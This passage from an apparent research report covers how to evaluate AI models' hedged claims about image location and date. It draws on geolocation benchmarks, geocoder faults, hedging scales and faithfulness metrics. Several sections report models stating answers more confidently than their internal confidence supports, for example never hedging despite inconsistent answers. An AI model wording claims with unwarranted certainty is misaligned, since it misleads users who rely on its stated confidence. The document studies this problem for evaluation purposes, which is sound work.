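Tonglet and colleagues tested five small open models (InternVL3-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Molmo2-8B) on TARA without search results. The models gave the exact date for 0.8% to 3.2% of images and the exact place for 16.0% to 32.5%. But with partial credit for near misses, all five scored higher on dates than on places. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 59.3 for date and 50.5 for place. A likely reason is that TARA covers only about 12 years and the prompt included the range of possible dates, so even a poor guess was seldom far off.

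Geng and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on the fact-checked images in M4FC: InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All five scored lower for date than for place. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 30.3 for date and 45.0 for place. But this scoring treats an error of one year as equal to an error of 1,000 kilometres, and a different ratio would change the gap.

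Exact dates are clearly harder for these models than exact places. The evidence on approximate dates is mixed, which is another reason to score the year, month and day separately.

### Errors from converting place names to coordinates

A distance score requires coordinates for whatever place the model names. A geocoder, which is software that looks up a place name and returns its coordinates, can introduce errors of its own. Zhang and Wang found four such faults in GeoHint, their experiment with imprecise hints:

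- The geocoder recognised "Shibuya", a district of Tokyo, but not "Shibuya (Miyamasuzaka)". It fell back on the position of the whole city and produced an error of 3.42 kilometres, which looked like an ordinary wrong answer.
- A long street has no single position. Meiji-dōri, an avenue in Tokyo, was the right answer if the model placed it in Shibuya and the wrong one if it placed it in Harajuku, but the street name alone couldn't separate the two.
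- When the geocoder found no match near the city that the model had named, it chose the best-known place with that name anywhere in the world. This turned one answer that nobody could verify into an error of 16,609 kilometres. Fixing the fault cut the number of errors above 1,000 kilometres from 976 to 459.
- For answers no more specific than "Paris", the geocoder used the city's central point, which happened to be 0.761 kilometres from one of the test sites. Anything within a kilometre counted as correct, so all these answers passed and raised the accuracy at that site by 20.7 percentage points.

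Before Zhang and Wang corrected these faults, their headline result was in the opposite direction. In two passages of the paper they attribute the reversal to a single fault, and in another they attribute it to all four. The fourth fault had hidden a drop in accuracy that they later reported. None of the faults was visible in the summary statistics, and the researchers found them only by reading individual records. An evaluator should likewise read a sample of individual answers, including some that the software marked as correct.

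Ambiguous place names need a further rule. If a model answers "Soho, London" for a photograph of SoHo in New York, a geocoder that searches near the true location will place the answer in New York, and the wrong answer will be scored as correct. Zhang and Wang therefore search near the city the model named. Their GeoVerify task instead avoids geocoding by asking whether a photograph was taken near a named place.

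A language model can compare place names instead, but its judgements need checking too. Wasi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, as the grader. They report that it agreed with human graders on abbreviations, synonyms and formatting. Even so, using a grader that is not under test would remove any suspicion that the grader favours its own answers.

### Images that should get no confident answer

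People who build accuracy tests usually discard images that nobody could locate. Zhang and Wang had a person and a vision model review 429 images independently, and the person rejected 65 that the model accepted. The person considered whether anything in the frame identified a location, but the model's checklist didn't include that question. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a blank wall could therefore pass the model's review.

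A test of hedging should keep some pictures that contain almost no evidence of where or when they were taken, such as the blank wall. Without them, the test can't show whether the assistant recognises that lack of evidence. If the assistant names a street for the blank wall, its wording should express strong doubt, though declining to answer would be better.

The evaluator must decide which levels of detail each picture supports, and human results can help. The experts in the TimeSpot study named the right season for 86.56% of images but came within an hour of the right time for only 57.89%, so a confident clock time would often be hard to justify from the picture alone. But the best models named the country more often than the experts did, so human performance isn't an upper limit. An item should count as having no confident answer only if both people and several models fail on it. The label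 also depends on the tools available, because a web search may identify a picture that has no useful clues in it.

Instructions to the model can prevent the expressions of uncertainty that the evaluator wants to measure. The TimeSpot prompt requires models to answer every question "regardless of certainty", and the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong. GeoHint's main instructions also forbade "unknown", so nearly every answer named a building. The permissive version allowed "unknown" for the district and the specific place, but not for the country or city.

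Requiring an answer and a confidence figure for every image gives the evaluator something to score even on the hardest images. When models can abstain, they tend to answer the images they find easy. A model that gets 40 of 100 images right when it has to answer might, if allowed to abstain, skip 44 and get 34 of the other 56 right. Its accuracy would rise from 40% to 61% without any improvement in its ability to recognise places. Both formats are useful, so the evaluator should run them on the same images and report the number of abstentions next to the accuracy.

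Neither format shows how an assistant hedges in conversation, where it uses phrases like "appears to be" instead of entering a number in a form. Measuring this requires another run with a question a user would ask, such as "Where and when was this taken?" The question should ask for both place and date if users normally do. In GTPred, GPT-4.1's combined score for location answers and reasoning was 0.6174 when the task also included the date and 0.5405 when it didn't.

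### Keeping the answers out of the test

If a model saw a test photograph and its caption during training, it can recall the answer, and its confidence will be better justified than it would be for a new picture. Li and colleagues argue that this did not affect their results. The website published its explanations between June 2024 and March 2025, after the training cutoffs of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 but before those of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. If leaked answers had helped, they reason, the Qwen and InternVL models should have done better than the other two, but they did worse.

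This is weak evidence, because a less capable model could lose even if some of the answers were in its training data. The publication dates are also for the explanations, not the photographs, so a picture from 1966 could have been online with its caption for many years before the website used it.

A model that has read about a news event may be able to date a photograph of it that the model has never seen. Tonglet and colleagues expect TARA and 5Pils-OOC to become easier as newer models learn about the events these datasets cover. Using such knowledge is legitimate, but it won't help with a picture of something that happened this week.

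New images are the best protection. Zhang and Wang designed their software to draw fresh samples from Mapillary, a public collection of street-level photographs, so an evaluator can restrict the test to pictures taken after a chosen date. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) adds new fact-checked claims every quarter, and models tested on it did worse on claims published after their training data ended. An evaluator should report results for images from before and after that point separately, because a single average could hide that a model is well calibrated on old events but overconfident about new ones.

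The image file can also reveal where or when the picture was taken. Removing the embedded metadata and replacing the file name is not enough, because some cameras print information on the picture itself. Zhang and Wang found nine images with GPS coordinates visible in the frame. The automatic review flagged six and the human reviewer excluded eight. Both missed the ninth, which stayed out of the test only because it happened not to be sampled.

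Results from blurred images may understate what an assistant can do with the originals. Wasi and colleagues blurred faces, number plates and house numbers to protect privacy, which also removed clues that a user's own upload would contain. In CJR's test, for example, a number plate helped Perplexity identify the Valencia floods.

### Testing with and without web search

Li and colleagues ran all their tests offline, so their results reflect only what the models could see and already knew. Most deployed assistants can search the web, and a test of the whole product needs to allow this. Web search makes some images too easy, however. Tonglet and colleagues did not test a reverse image search system on TARA because it would find the New York Times article that the photograph came from.

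If an image has been fact-checked, a search may find the fact-check. Geng and colleagues supplied web pages from a reverse image search but removed pages by fact-checking organisations and pages published after the claim. Evaluators testing a deployed product can't remove pages from the live web, so they should record which pages the assistant opened and report separately on answers that relied on a fact-check.

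Images that reverse image search can't find online should also form a separate group. The search returned no web pages for 172 of the 624 images in 5Pils-OOC. For such cases, Tonglet and colleagues built a system that looks for related articles in a newspaper archive and passes the top three to the model. This improved the overall score of all five models on TARA, but in a sample of 50 images, the articles led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abandon six right locations while correcting five wrong ones. A test set should include some images with misleading search results to show whether the assistant becomes more confident whenever it has an article to cite.

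### Regional balance and size

A test set can include many countries and still cover the world unevenly. TimeSpot includes 80 countries, but all 1,455 of its images are counted under Asia, Europe, North America or South America, leaving none for Africa or Oceania. Mapillary has many photographs of Western Europe and North America, but Zhang and Wang point out a large gap in mainland China. M4FC covers 159 countries, and Asia and Africa are among its three best-represented continents, so it would be a better source for checking whether "probably" is equally reliable in different regions.

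That comparison needs enough images in each region. If an assistant is right on 70% of 20 images, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. With 200 images, it is about 6 points. Dividing the answers by hedge makes each sample smaller, because an assistant that says "probably" a quarter of the time will use it on only about 50 of the 200 images. GTPred has 370 images from 79 countries, or fewer than five per country on average, which is too few to measure hedge accuracy by country.

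Several photographs of the same street add less information than the same number of photographs of different streets, because a model that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Zhang and Wang therefore treated each site as one unit when they calculated uncertainty, which made some of their margins of error 1.8 times as wide.

### The lack of video test sets

None of these collections measures how confident a model is about where or when a video was filmed. TimeSpot, GTPred, TARA, 5Pils-OOC and M4FC contain only still images. Geng and colleagues explain that fact-checking articles usually include only a screenshot of a video, and that platforms have often removed the original.

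VERITAS includes videos, but Rothermel and colleagues score whether a claim is acceptable as presented, not whether a model can name where and when a clip was filmed. Their annotations record whether each clip appeared in its proper context, so the collection could help an evaluator find miscaptioned footage, but the evaluator would still have to take the true place and date from the fact-checking articles. A clip may also need more than one label, because a camera in a moving car can pass through several towns and an edited video can combine footage from different years.

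## Turning hedging phrases into probabilities

An assistant answers the test questions in ordinary prose, such as "This is probably Marseille, photographed in 2016." Before an evaluator can check whether the hedges match how often the claims are correct, someone has to separate the claims, work out which hedge applies to which claim, and decide what probability each hedge stands for.

### Coding the answers

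The coder, a person or a language model, splits each answer into claims about place, date and photographer, notes how specific each claim is, and then gives it one of five codes.

| Code | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "This is Marseille." | The claim, with "no hedge" as its category |
| Hedge | "This is probably Marseille." | The claim and the exact phrase |
| List of alternatives | "This is Marseille or Genoa." | Every place named, in order |
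| Abstention | "I can't tell which city this is." | The level at which the assistant made no claim |
| Privacy refusal | "I can't help locate a private home." | The refusal, outside the calibration results |

Flat assertions need their own category so that the evaluator can check whether they are right more often than hedged claims. A list of alternatives, such as "Marseille or Genoa", doesn't show how likely each place is, so a coder who assigned 50% to each would be inventing the numbers. It is better to mark whether the list contains the right place and to report lists separately, since an assistant could always be right by naming enough cities. "Probably Marseille, but possibly Genoa" does rank the two cities, so the coder can record it as two hedged claims.

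An assistant abstains when the picture offers too little evidence, whereas it makes a privacy refusal when a rule limits what it may reveal. An assistant that declines to locate a house for privacy reasons might have been able to name the street. If the evaluator counted such refusals as abstentions, the assistant would seem better at recognising weak evidence than it is. Some answers, such as "I can't identify this location", don't give a reason, and the coder should mark them as unclear.

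A language model can do much of this work. Liu and Cohan split answers into sentences and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract the hedge from each. When they checked 300 samples by hand, 97% of the extracted hedges were correct and none had been missed. But they had told the models under test to use at most one hedge per sentence, and discarded sentences with more. "This is probably Izmir, possibly in 2020" would be discarded, so answers about provenance need each claim coded separately, even when two claims share a sentence.

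### Which claim a hedge covers

Suppose an assistant answers, "This is probably the Old Port in Marseille. The photo dates from 2016, but I can't tell who took it." The coder records a hedged claim for the place, an unhedged claim for the year and an abstention for the photographer.

If the picture shows the Old Port in 2012, the claim about the place, hedged with "probably", was correct, and the unhedged claim about the date was wrong. A coder who applied "probably" to the whole answer would record one wrong claim with that hedge. This would make "probably" look less reliable than it is and hide the confident error about the date.

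A claim can also contain one hedge for a wider area and another for a place within it. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for American intelligence analysts, Sherman Kent gives the example of an event that will almost certainly happen in a river delta, "perhaps in Saigon itself". The coder should record "almost certainly" for the delta and "perhaps" for the city.

When two hedges apply to the same claim, a coder shouldn't multiply their probabilities. In "we believe it likely", each expression means about 75% on Kent's scale, so multiplying them would give 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. Kent calls this ridiculous because writers who add "we believe" rarely mean to lower the odds. He treats "likely" as the only part that expresses a probability. A coder can follow that rule or record the whole phrase as a separate hedge.

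Multiplication is appropriate when one hedge covers two claims, as in "This is probably Marseille in 2016." If the hedge applies to the whole statement, it describes the chance that both the place and the year are right. Suppose the assistant names the right place for 80 of 100 photographs, and the right year for 60% of those 80. Then

P(place and year) = P(place) × P(year, given the right place) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

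The combined claim is therefore wrong slightly more often than it is right, although the place alone is right 80% of the time.

The 0.6 must be the assistant's accuracy on the year, measured only on the photographs it places correctly. Suppose it also gets the year right for 5 of the 20 photographs it places incorrectly. Its overall accuracy on the year is then 53%, and multiplying 0.8 by 0.53 gives 0.42 instead of the correct 0.48. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to count how often both claims are right.

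### Three ways to give a hedge a number

An evaluator can ask readers what probability they take "probably" to mean, ask the model what it means by the word, or count how often claims with "probably" are right (the word's hedge accuracy). The three results can differ. Suppose readers take the word to mean 75%, the model gives 80%, and 45% of the claims are correct. The 30-point gap between the readers' number and the accuracy misleads users. The model's number would matter to users only if the product displayed it, but it can help a developer see why the wording is wrong.

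### How readers interpret hedges

Kent's 1964 essay opens with an officer reporting on a photo-reconnaissance flight. The officer stated the location of a new airfield as fact, because the crew knew exactly where they had flown. But the officer said only that it was "almost certainly" a military airfield, because the evidence, such as the military aircraft parked there, was strong but circumstantial.

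Kent became interested in hedging phrases after an intelligence estimate of March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed much less. When Kent asked the other board members who had approved the wording, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Kent and a colleague then proposed a fixed scale that matched phrases to probabilities.

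| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. Many colleagues ignored or opposed his scale, and Kent gave up on printing it in every estimate.

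Kent's scale sets out how he wanted people to use the words. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, measured how people understood them. In the survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave each expression a probability or marked it as impossible to quantify. These are the analysts' answers for some expressions that also appear in assistants' replies.

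| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Seems likely | 70% | 80% |
| Apparently | 70% | 58% |
| Suggests | 60% | 58% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |

The most common answer for "seems likely" was the same as for "likely", which supports Kent's advice not to multiply. "Seems" on its own was much less clear. At least a fifth of respondents said no number fitted it, and most of the others' answers were between 30% and 80%. The survey didn't include "appears to be", but its meaning is so close to "seems" that an evaluator shouldn't give it a single number without asking readers first.

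A more recent experiment with members of the public found the same general order but wide individual variation. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." Participants estimated how probable the speaker thought the statement was, in steps of 5 percentage points. The statements were about strangers, so participants could not rely on their own knowledge. On average across 14 expressions, only 28% of answers matched the most common answer for that expression. An evaluator who replaces "likely" with a single number therefore describes a typical reader, and many readers will understand the word differently.

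The text around a hedge also affects how readers understand it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. These models are now old, but the experiment was mainly about the readers. With the models' ordinary explanations, people would rate a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence would be higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

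The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three lengths. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them pick out the right answers. A reader may therefore take an assistant's "probably" to mean more after five paragraphs of analysis of a photograph than in a single sentence.

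Steyvers and colleagues also looked at just the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers can make use of informative hedges.

### Asking a model what a hedge means

Belem and colleagues gave the same task to ten language models from 2024 or earlier. Seven of them, including GPT-4 and Gemini, matched the most common human readings more closely than the average person did. This suggests that a model could replace a survey of readers.

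But the probability a model assigned to a hedge depended on whether the statement agreed with what the model had learned. For general-knowledge statements, such as which city is called the Big Apple, the six best models gave the same hedge a probability 7 points higher on average when the statement was true than when it was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In another test, with 400 school-science statements, the gap was between about 6 and 17 points for nine of the ten models.

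A language model used to grade answers may assign different probabilities to the same hedging word depending on the place named. If the grader recognises the Old Port in Marseille, it may give "possibly Marseille" a higher probability than "possibly Genoa". The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the place name with a neutral label before passing the phrase to the grader.

Terranova and colleagues used a method that relies less on a model's judgement. They had native speakers rate 560 hedged answers, then estimated the meaning of a new phrase by averaging the ratings of the most similar phrases among these. They masked the letter of the chosen answer so that the software compared only the wording. The estimates were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18.3 for a version of Llama 3.1 they had trained for the same task.

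A developer might also ask an assistant what it means by "probably". Belem and colleagues didn't test this, because they had models interpret other speakers' hedges. A model could give a sensible definition that doesn't match how it uses the word when answering questions about photographs.

### How hedge accuracy changes with the questions

Hedge accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, but a figure measured on one set of questions may not hold for another.

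When Liu and colleagues applied figures from one set of text questions to another, the average error was about 18 percentage points. This was no better than the error of about 17 points in the percentages that the models gave when asked for a number. The ranking of hedges by reliability changed too. If one phrase was more reliable than another on medical questions, it often wasn't on legal ones. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

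The accuracy of claims with a given hedge largely followed the model's overall accuracy on each set, with an average correlation of 0.76. The models tended to use the same phrases on easy and hard questions, and claims with those phrases were right less often on the hard ones.

The same thing could happen to a table of hedge accuracies that an evaluator builds from holiday photographs and applies to war footage. Suppose an assistant uses "probably" 120 times in each collection, and those claims are right for 90% of images with a recognisable landmark and 30% of images without one.

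| | With a landmark | Without a landmark | Accuracy of "probably" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photographs | 90 of 100 right | 6 of 20 right | 80% |
| War footage | 27 of 30 right | 27 of 90 right | 45% |

Claims hedged with this word are equally accurate for each type of image in both collections, but their overall accuracy falls from 80% for the holiday images to 45% for the war footage because the war footage contains fewer landmarks. Someone who relied on the 80% figure when checking war footage would trust the assistant far too much. Accuracy on real war footage could be even lower if false captions mislead the assistant.

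An evaluator could group the images by difficulty and adjust for the mix, but this works only if the groups capture what makes the images hard. Measuring hedge accuracy on labelled war footage is safer. Rare hedges will still be hard to measure. Liu and colleagues give a margin of error of about 23 percentage points for a hedge that appears only 10 times.

Their results may not carry over exactly to provenance claims. They tested text questions with short, fixed answers, and told the models to include one hedge in every reply. The models were from 2024, and the more accurate ones used hedges more consistently, so today's assistants may be more consistent. But Liu and Cohan found that the internal confidence behind each hedge still shifted between tasks in newer models such as GPT-5.

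### Differences between languages

A table of the probabilities that English speakers attach to each hedge may not suit users who ask in other languages. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at different levels of confidence, in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Native speakers then marked the lowest and highest probability that each answer seemed to express. Between seven and ten people rated each phrase.

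Their ranges were wide in every language, from an average of 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi. To preserve this spread, the researchers represented each phrase by a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 (a beta distribution) instead of a single number. A phrase that everyone understands in the same way has a narrow curve, and the curve widens as the phrase gets vaguer.

Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest hedges higher probabilities than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower probabilities. An evaluator who translated Japanese answers into English and used English speakers' probabilities could therefore overestimate how confident the answers sounded to the people who asked. Japanese speakers also disagreed more. For a quarter of the Japanese phrases, the raters fell into two groups whose ranges didn't overlap,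 compared with about 14% in English. Some of these Japanese phrases contained two hedges, such as one meaning roughly "I can't say for certain, but it may be A."

The study can't fully separate differences between readers from differences between phrases. GPT-5 mini wrote new phrases in each language, so the "confident" Japanese phrases may simply have been weaker than the English ones. The researchers also removed raters who gave very low numbers to confident phrases or very high numbers to doubtful ones. This excluded three of the ten Hindi raters and none of the English ones. Some of those three may have been careful people who read the phrases differently.

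They also compared these readings with the accuracy of 23 versions of openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Internal confidence from token probabilities matched accuracy best. Hedges, as readers would interpret them, did worse, and the percentages the models stated did worst. When a smaller group of models had to answer without a list of options, which is closer to naming a place in a photograph, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 49 percentage points compared with 54. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so leading assistants may do better.

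Calibration was best in English, and the difference was statistically significant for every language except French. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the models' lower accuracy in other languages. An assistant that passes a test in English therefore needs separate tests in the other languages its users speak, covering both how readers understand the hedges and how often the claims are right.

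### Hedges that express politeness or caution

People sometimes hedge for reasons other than uncertainty. "I think this may be Athens" can be a polite way to correct someone who thinks the photo shows Izmir, and "appears to be" can protect the writer from blame. Kent complained that intelligence analysts used "appears" and "seems" to avoid responsibility, without explaining what had given them that impression. An assistant that learned from human writing could have picked up the same habits. On this view, not every hedge should be read as expressing a probability.

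The main reply is that users respond to a phrase even though they can't see why the assistant chose it. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the researchers dictated the wording, so "I am not sure" didn't reflect the model's confidence, but it still lowered people's trust. This is evidence that wording affects what people believe, but its effect on what they do is less clear. Matching the wording to the models' confidence didn't improve participants' own answers, apparently because they knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. Someone deciding whether to share a photograph can wait, which is easier than finding a better answer, but these experiments didn't test that.

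Hedge accuracy is also a valid measure whatever the reason for the hedge. If "appears to be" is only a habit, the results should show that claims containing it are right about as often as flat assertions.

The objection that some hedges are only polite is more convincing as an argument against assigning a phrase the same probability in every conversation. An evaluator can test for politeness by asking about the same photographs twice, once with no caption and once with a false one. If the assistant gives the same correct answers both times but adds "I think" or "may be" only when it contradicts the user, the extra hedges are probably polite. The evaluator should then report the accuracy of claims with those hedges separately for questions with captions.

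## Comparing hedges with the model's own confidence

Hedge accuracy measures how often claims with "probably" are right, but it doesn't explain why the wording misleads. The model's answers may vary when the question is repeated, showing uncertainty that the wording doesn't convey, or the model may give the same wrong answer each time. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to estimate the model's internal confidence separately from its wording.

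### Estimating internal confidence

One method uses the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote the answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averaged these probabilities over the answer:

confidence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ) / *t*,

where *t* is the number of tokens. This average can be too high for place names. Suppose a model writes "Marseille" as three tokens, with a probability of 0.40 for the first and 0.99 for each of the others, because few names fit once the first is in place. The average is 0.79, but the probability of the whole name is 0.40 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.39. Multiplying is therefore safer for a name, although it still misses any probability that the model gave to other ways of writing the same place.

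A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability that it gives to the word "True".

Another method is to ask the same question many times, in separate conversations, and count how many answers agree. This requires some randomness in the answers, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the answers will be nearly identical even if the model was close to choosing another country. Agreement measured at different temperatures isn't comparable.

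A third method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be correct. This requires many answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Does it work through a public interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | Only if the provider returns it |
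| Agreement | Repeated answers to the same question | Yes |
| Probe | The model's activations and a set of marked answers | No |

Ferdous notes that an earlier study of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus had to rely on stated confidence because its researchers had no access to token probabilities. Measuring agreement between repeated answers is the most widely usable method, but 20 extra answers make each test question about 21 times as expensive. If the product can search the web, the answers may also differ because the searches returned different pages, so the result describes the whole product, not just the model.

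### Twenty answers about one photograph

Suppose an assistant's answer to a user is "This is Turkey". The evaluator asks 20 more times, and the answers name Turkey 9 times, Greece 6 times and Lebanon 5 times. Internal confidence in Turkey is 9/20 = 0.45. If readers take a flat assertion to mean 95%, the gap is

0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50.

The table compares this answer with others the assistant could have given, using the most common readings of "probably" and "possibly" in Wark's survey.

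| Answer | How readers take it | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is Turkey." | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "This is probably Turkey." | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "This is possibly Turkey." | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| "This is the eastern Mediterranean." | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The assistant could have reduced the gap either by hedging more or by naming a larger area. With a larger area, it would no longer identify the country, but it could answer without hedging because all 20 answers fall within that area.

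Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. Over a much longer run, the share of answers naming Turkey could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. Even at 65%, the flat assertion would be 30 points too strong. But twenty samples are too few to tell whether a hedge that readers take as 50% would fit better than one they take as 60%.

### Grouping answers by meaning and level of detail

These counts depend on sorting the answers correctly by country. Suppose the nine answers for Turkey include three that say "Turkey", two "Türkiye", two "Izmir" and two "Bodrum", while all six for Greece say "Greece". A program that counts identical text would put Greece first with 30% and give Turkey only 15%.

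Comparing answers by meaning solves part of the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups two answers together if each implies the other. This would usually group "Turkey" with "Türkiye", but it would separate "Turkey" from "Izmir", because "Izmir" implies Turkey but "Turkey" doesn't imply Izmir. To measure the model's confidence in the country, an evaluator should convert every answer to a country before counting.

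The choice of rule matters more for the city. If the delivered answer had been "This is Izmir", the same 20 answers would give three different figures.

| Rule | Confidence in Turkey | Confidence in Izmir |
|---|---|---|
| Count answers that name the place or somewhere in it | 45% | 10% |
| Count answers that don't contradict it | 45% | 35% |
| Count answers that leave it open as half | 45% | 22.5% |

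The 2024 study by Yona and colleagues used the second rule, which can make a specific claim look well supported when it isn't. If one answer were "Izmir" and the other 19 were only "Turkey", no answer would contradict Izmir, so confidence in it would be 95% or more under this rule, regardless of how the model would have answered if asked for a city. Liu and Cohan gave half credit when an answer neither supported nor contradicted the claim, which produces the third row if "Turkey" counts as neither.

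To measure a model's confidence in a city, the evaluator should ask for a city in every sample. Discarding answers that don't name one would bias the results toward easy pictures, because models tend to be confident about those and answer in detail when they are confident. Zhang and Wang decided against such filtering for this reason in their study of location hints.

### The faithfulness measure

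Yona and colleagues turned the gap between wording and internal confidence into a score. They define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give a claim after reading only the answer. The score is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average covers all the claims in an answer. "This is Turkey" scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

Now suppose the assistant had said "This is Turkey, probably in 2019", and 70% of the samples were compatible with 2019. The gap for the year is 0.05, so the whole answer scores 1 − (0.50 + 0.05)/2 = 0.725. Averaging the gaps partly masks the assistant's overconfidence about the country. The formula also does not distinguish too much hedging from too little. An evaluator of provenance claims should record the gap for each claim separately, along with its direction.

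Average faithfulness over a test set depends heavily on the questions. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is 1 and its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. It would score 0.90 on easy photographs and 0.45 on hard ones without any change in how it writes. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and gave each group equal weight. A model that never hedges or hedges at random then scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful model still scores 1.

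One study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three Gemini models on two sets of factual text questions, scoring how well their hedging matched their confidence. With ordinary instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They never hedged, even though they often gave different answers when asked the same question again. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, but the link between hedging and confidence remained weak. The scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer, so they don't reward a model for abstaining when it should.

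*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch in more recent models. Better prompts, including those Liu and colleagues developed for *MetaFaith*, can reduce it.

### Whether a model uses each hedge consistently

The faithfulness score depends on how people understand a model's words. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, such as writing "perhaps" whenever its answers agree about 80% of the time. People would misread it, but a developer could measure what each word meant and translate it. Liu and Cohan tested whether models do this in May 2026.

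The researchers tested 13 models: three versions of Gemini, three of GPT-5, five sizes of Qwen3 and two of Llama 3. They asked the models to hedge when answering text questions from 11 datasets covering trivia, school science, common sense, logical inference and the detection of false statements. For each sentence, they drew 20 further responses to estimate the model's internal confidence, then averaged these estimates for every hedge that a model had used at least 10 times. They treated sentences with no hedge as another category.

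The results for one model, Qwen3-32B, show what went wrong. The figures are its average internal confidence when it used each word.

| Hedge | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence was much higher when it said "possibly" on a science question than when it said "likely" on a factual one. Among the factual questions, its confidence was slightly higher with "might" than with "probably". A table for converting hedges into confidence levels that was based on one type of question would not work for the other.

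Liu and Cohan used seven measures to check how general this was. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a spread of 0.20 means the standard deviation is 20% of the average.

| What they measured | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when using a hedge's value on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error on questions from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
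| Spread of one hedge's value across datasets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Spread of different hedges' values within a dataset | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Correlation between the order of hedges in two datasets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation of a hedge's value with accuracy across datasets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation of a hedge's value with faithfulness across datasets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Whether a model hedged at all was more informative than which hedge it chose. The order of hedges seemed fairly stable when unhedged sentences were included, with correlations of 0.68 or more for most models. Removing those sentences lowered the correlation for 11 of the 13 models, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5.

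Larger models within a family generally used each hedge more consistently, but they didn't separate the hedges more clearly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest spread between hedges, at 0.08. This could be because their answers nearly always agreed, leaving little variation in confidence for the hedges to reflect. Liu and Cohan reject this explanation because internal confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 on each dataset. That is weak evidence, since a few unusual answers can stretch the range even if almost all the rest are near 1.

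Another limitation is that the models were told to hedge, which may have produced words they wouldn't otherwise have used. In one case GPT-5 answered "It was likely Brent" although its internal confidence was 1.00. The study also doesn't cover images or long reasoning. Still, it gives evaluators good reason not to assume that "likely" reflects the same internal confidence for a famous landmark as for an unmarked street.

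### Stated and internal confidence about images

In July 2026, Ferdous compared internal and stated confidence in two small vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which have about 2 billion parameters each. Internal confidence was the average token probability, and stated confidence was a number from 0 to 100 that the model had to write. For each of 100 food photographs, the models chose the dish from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of damage to the images, each at three levels of severity, which gave 3,800 answers in total.

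The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. These are some of the results for Qwen2-VL.

| Images | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
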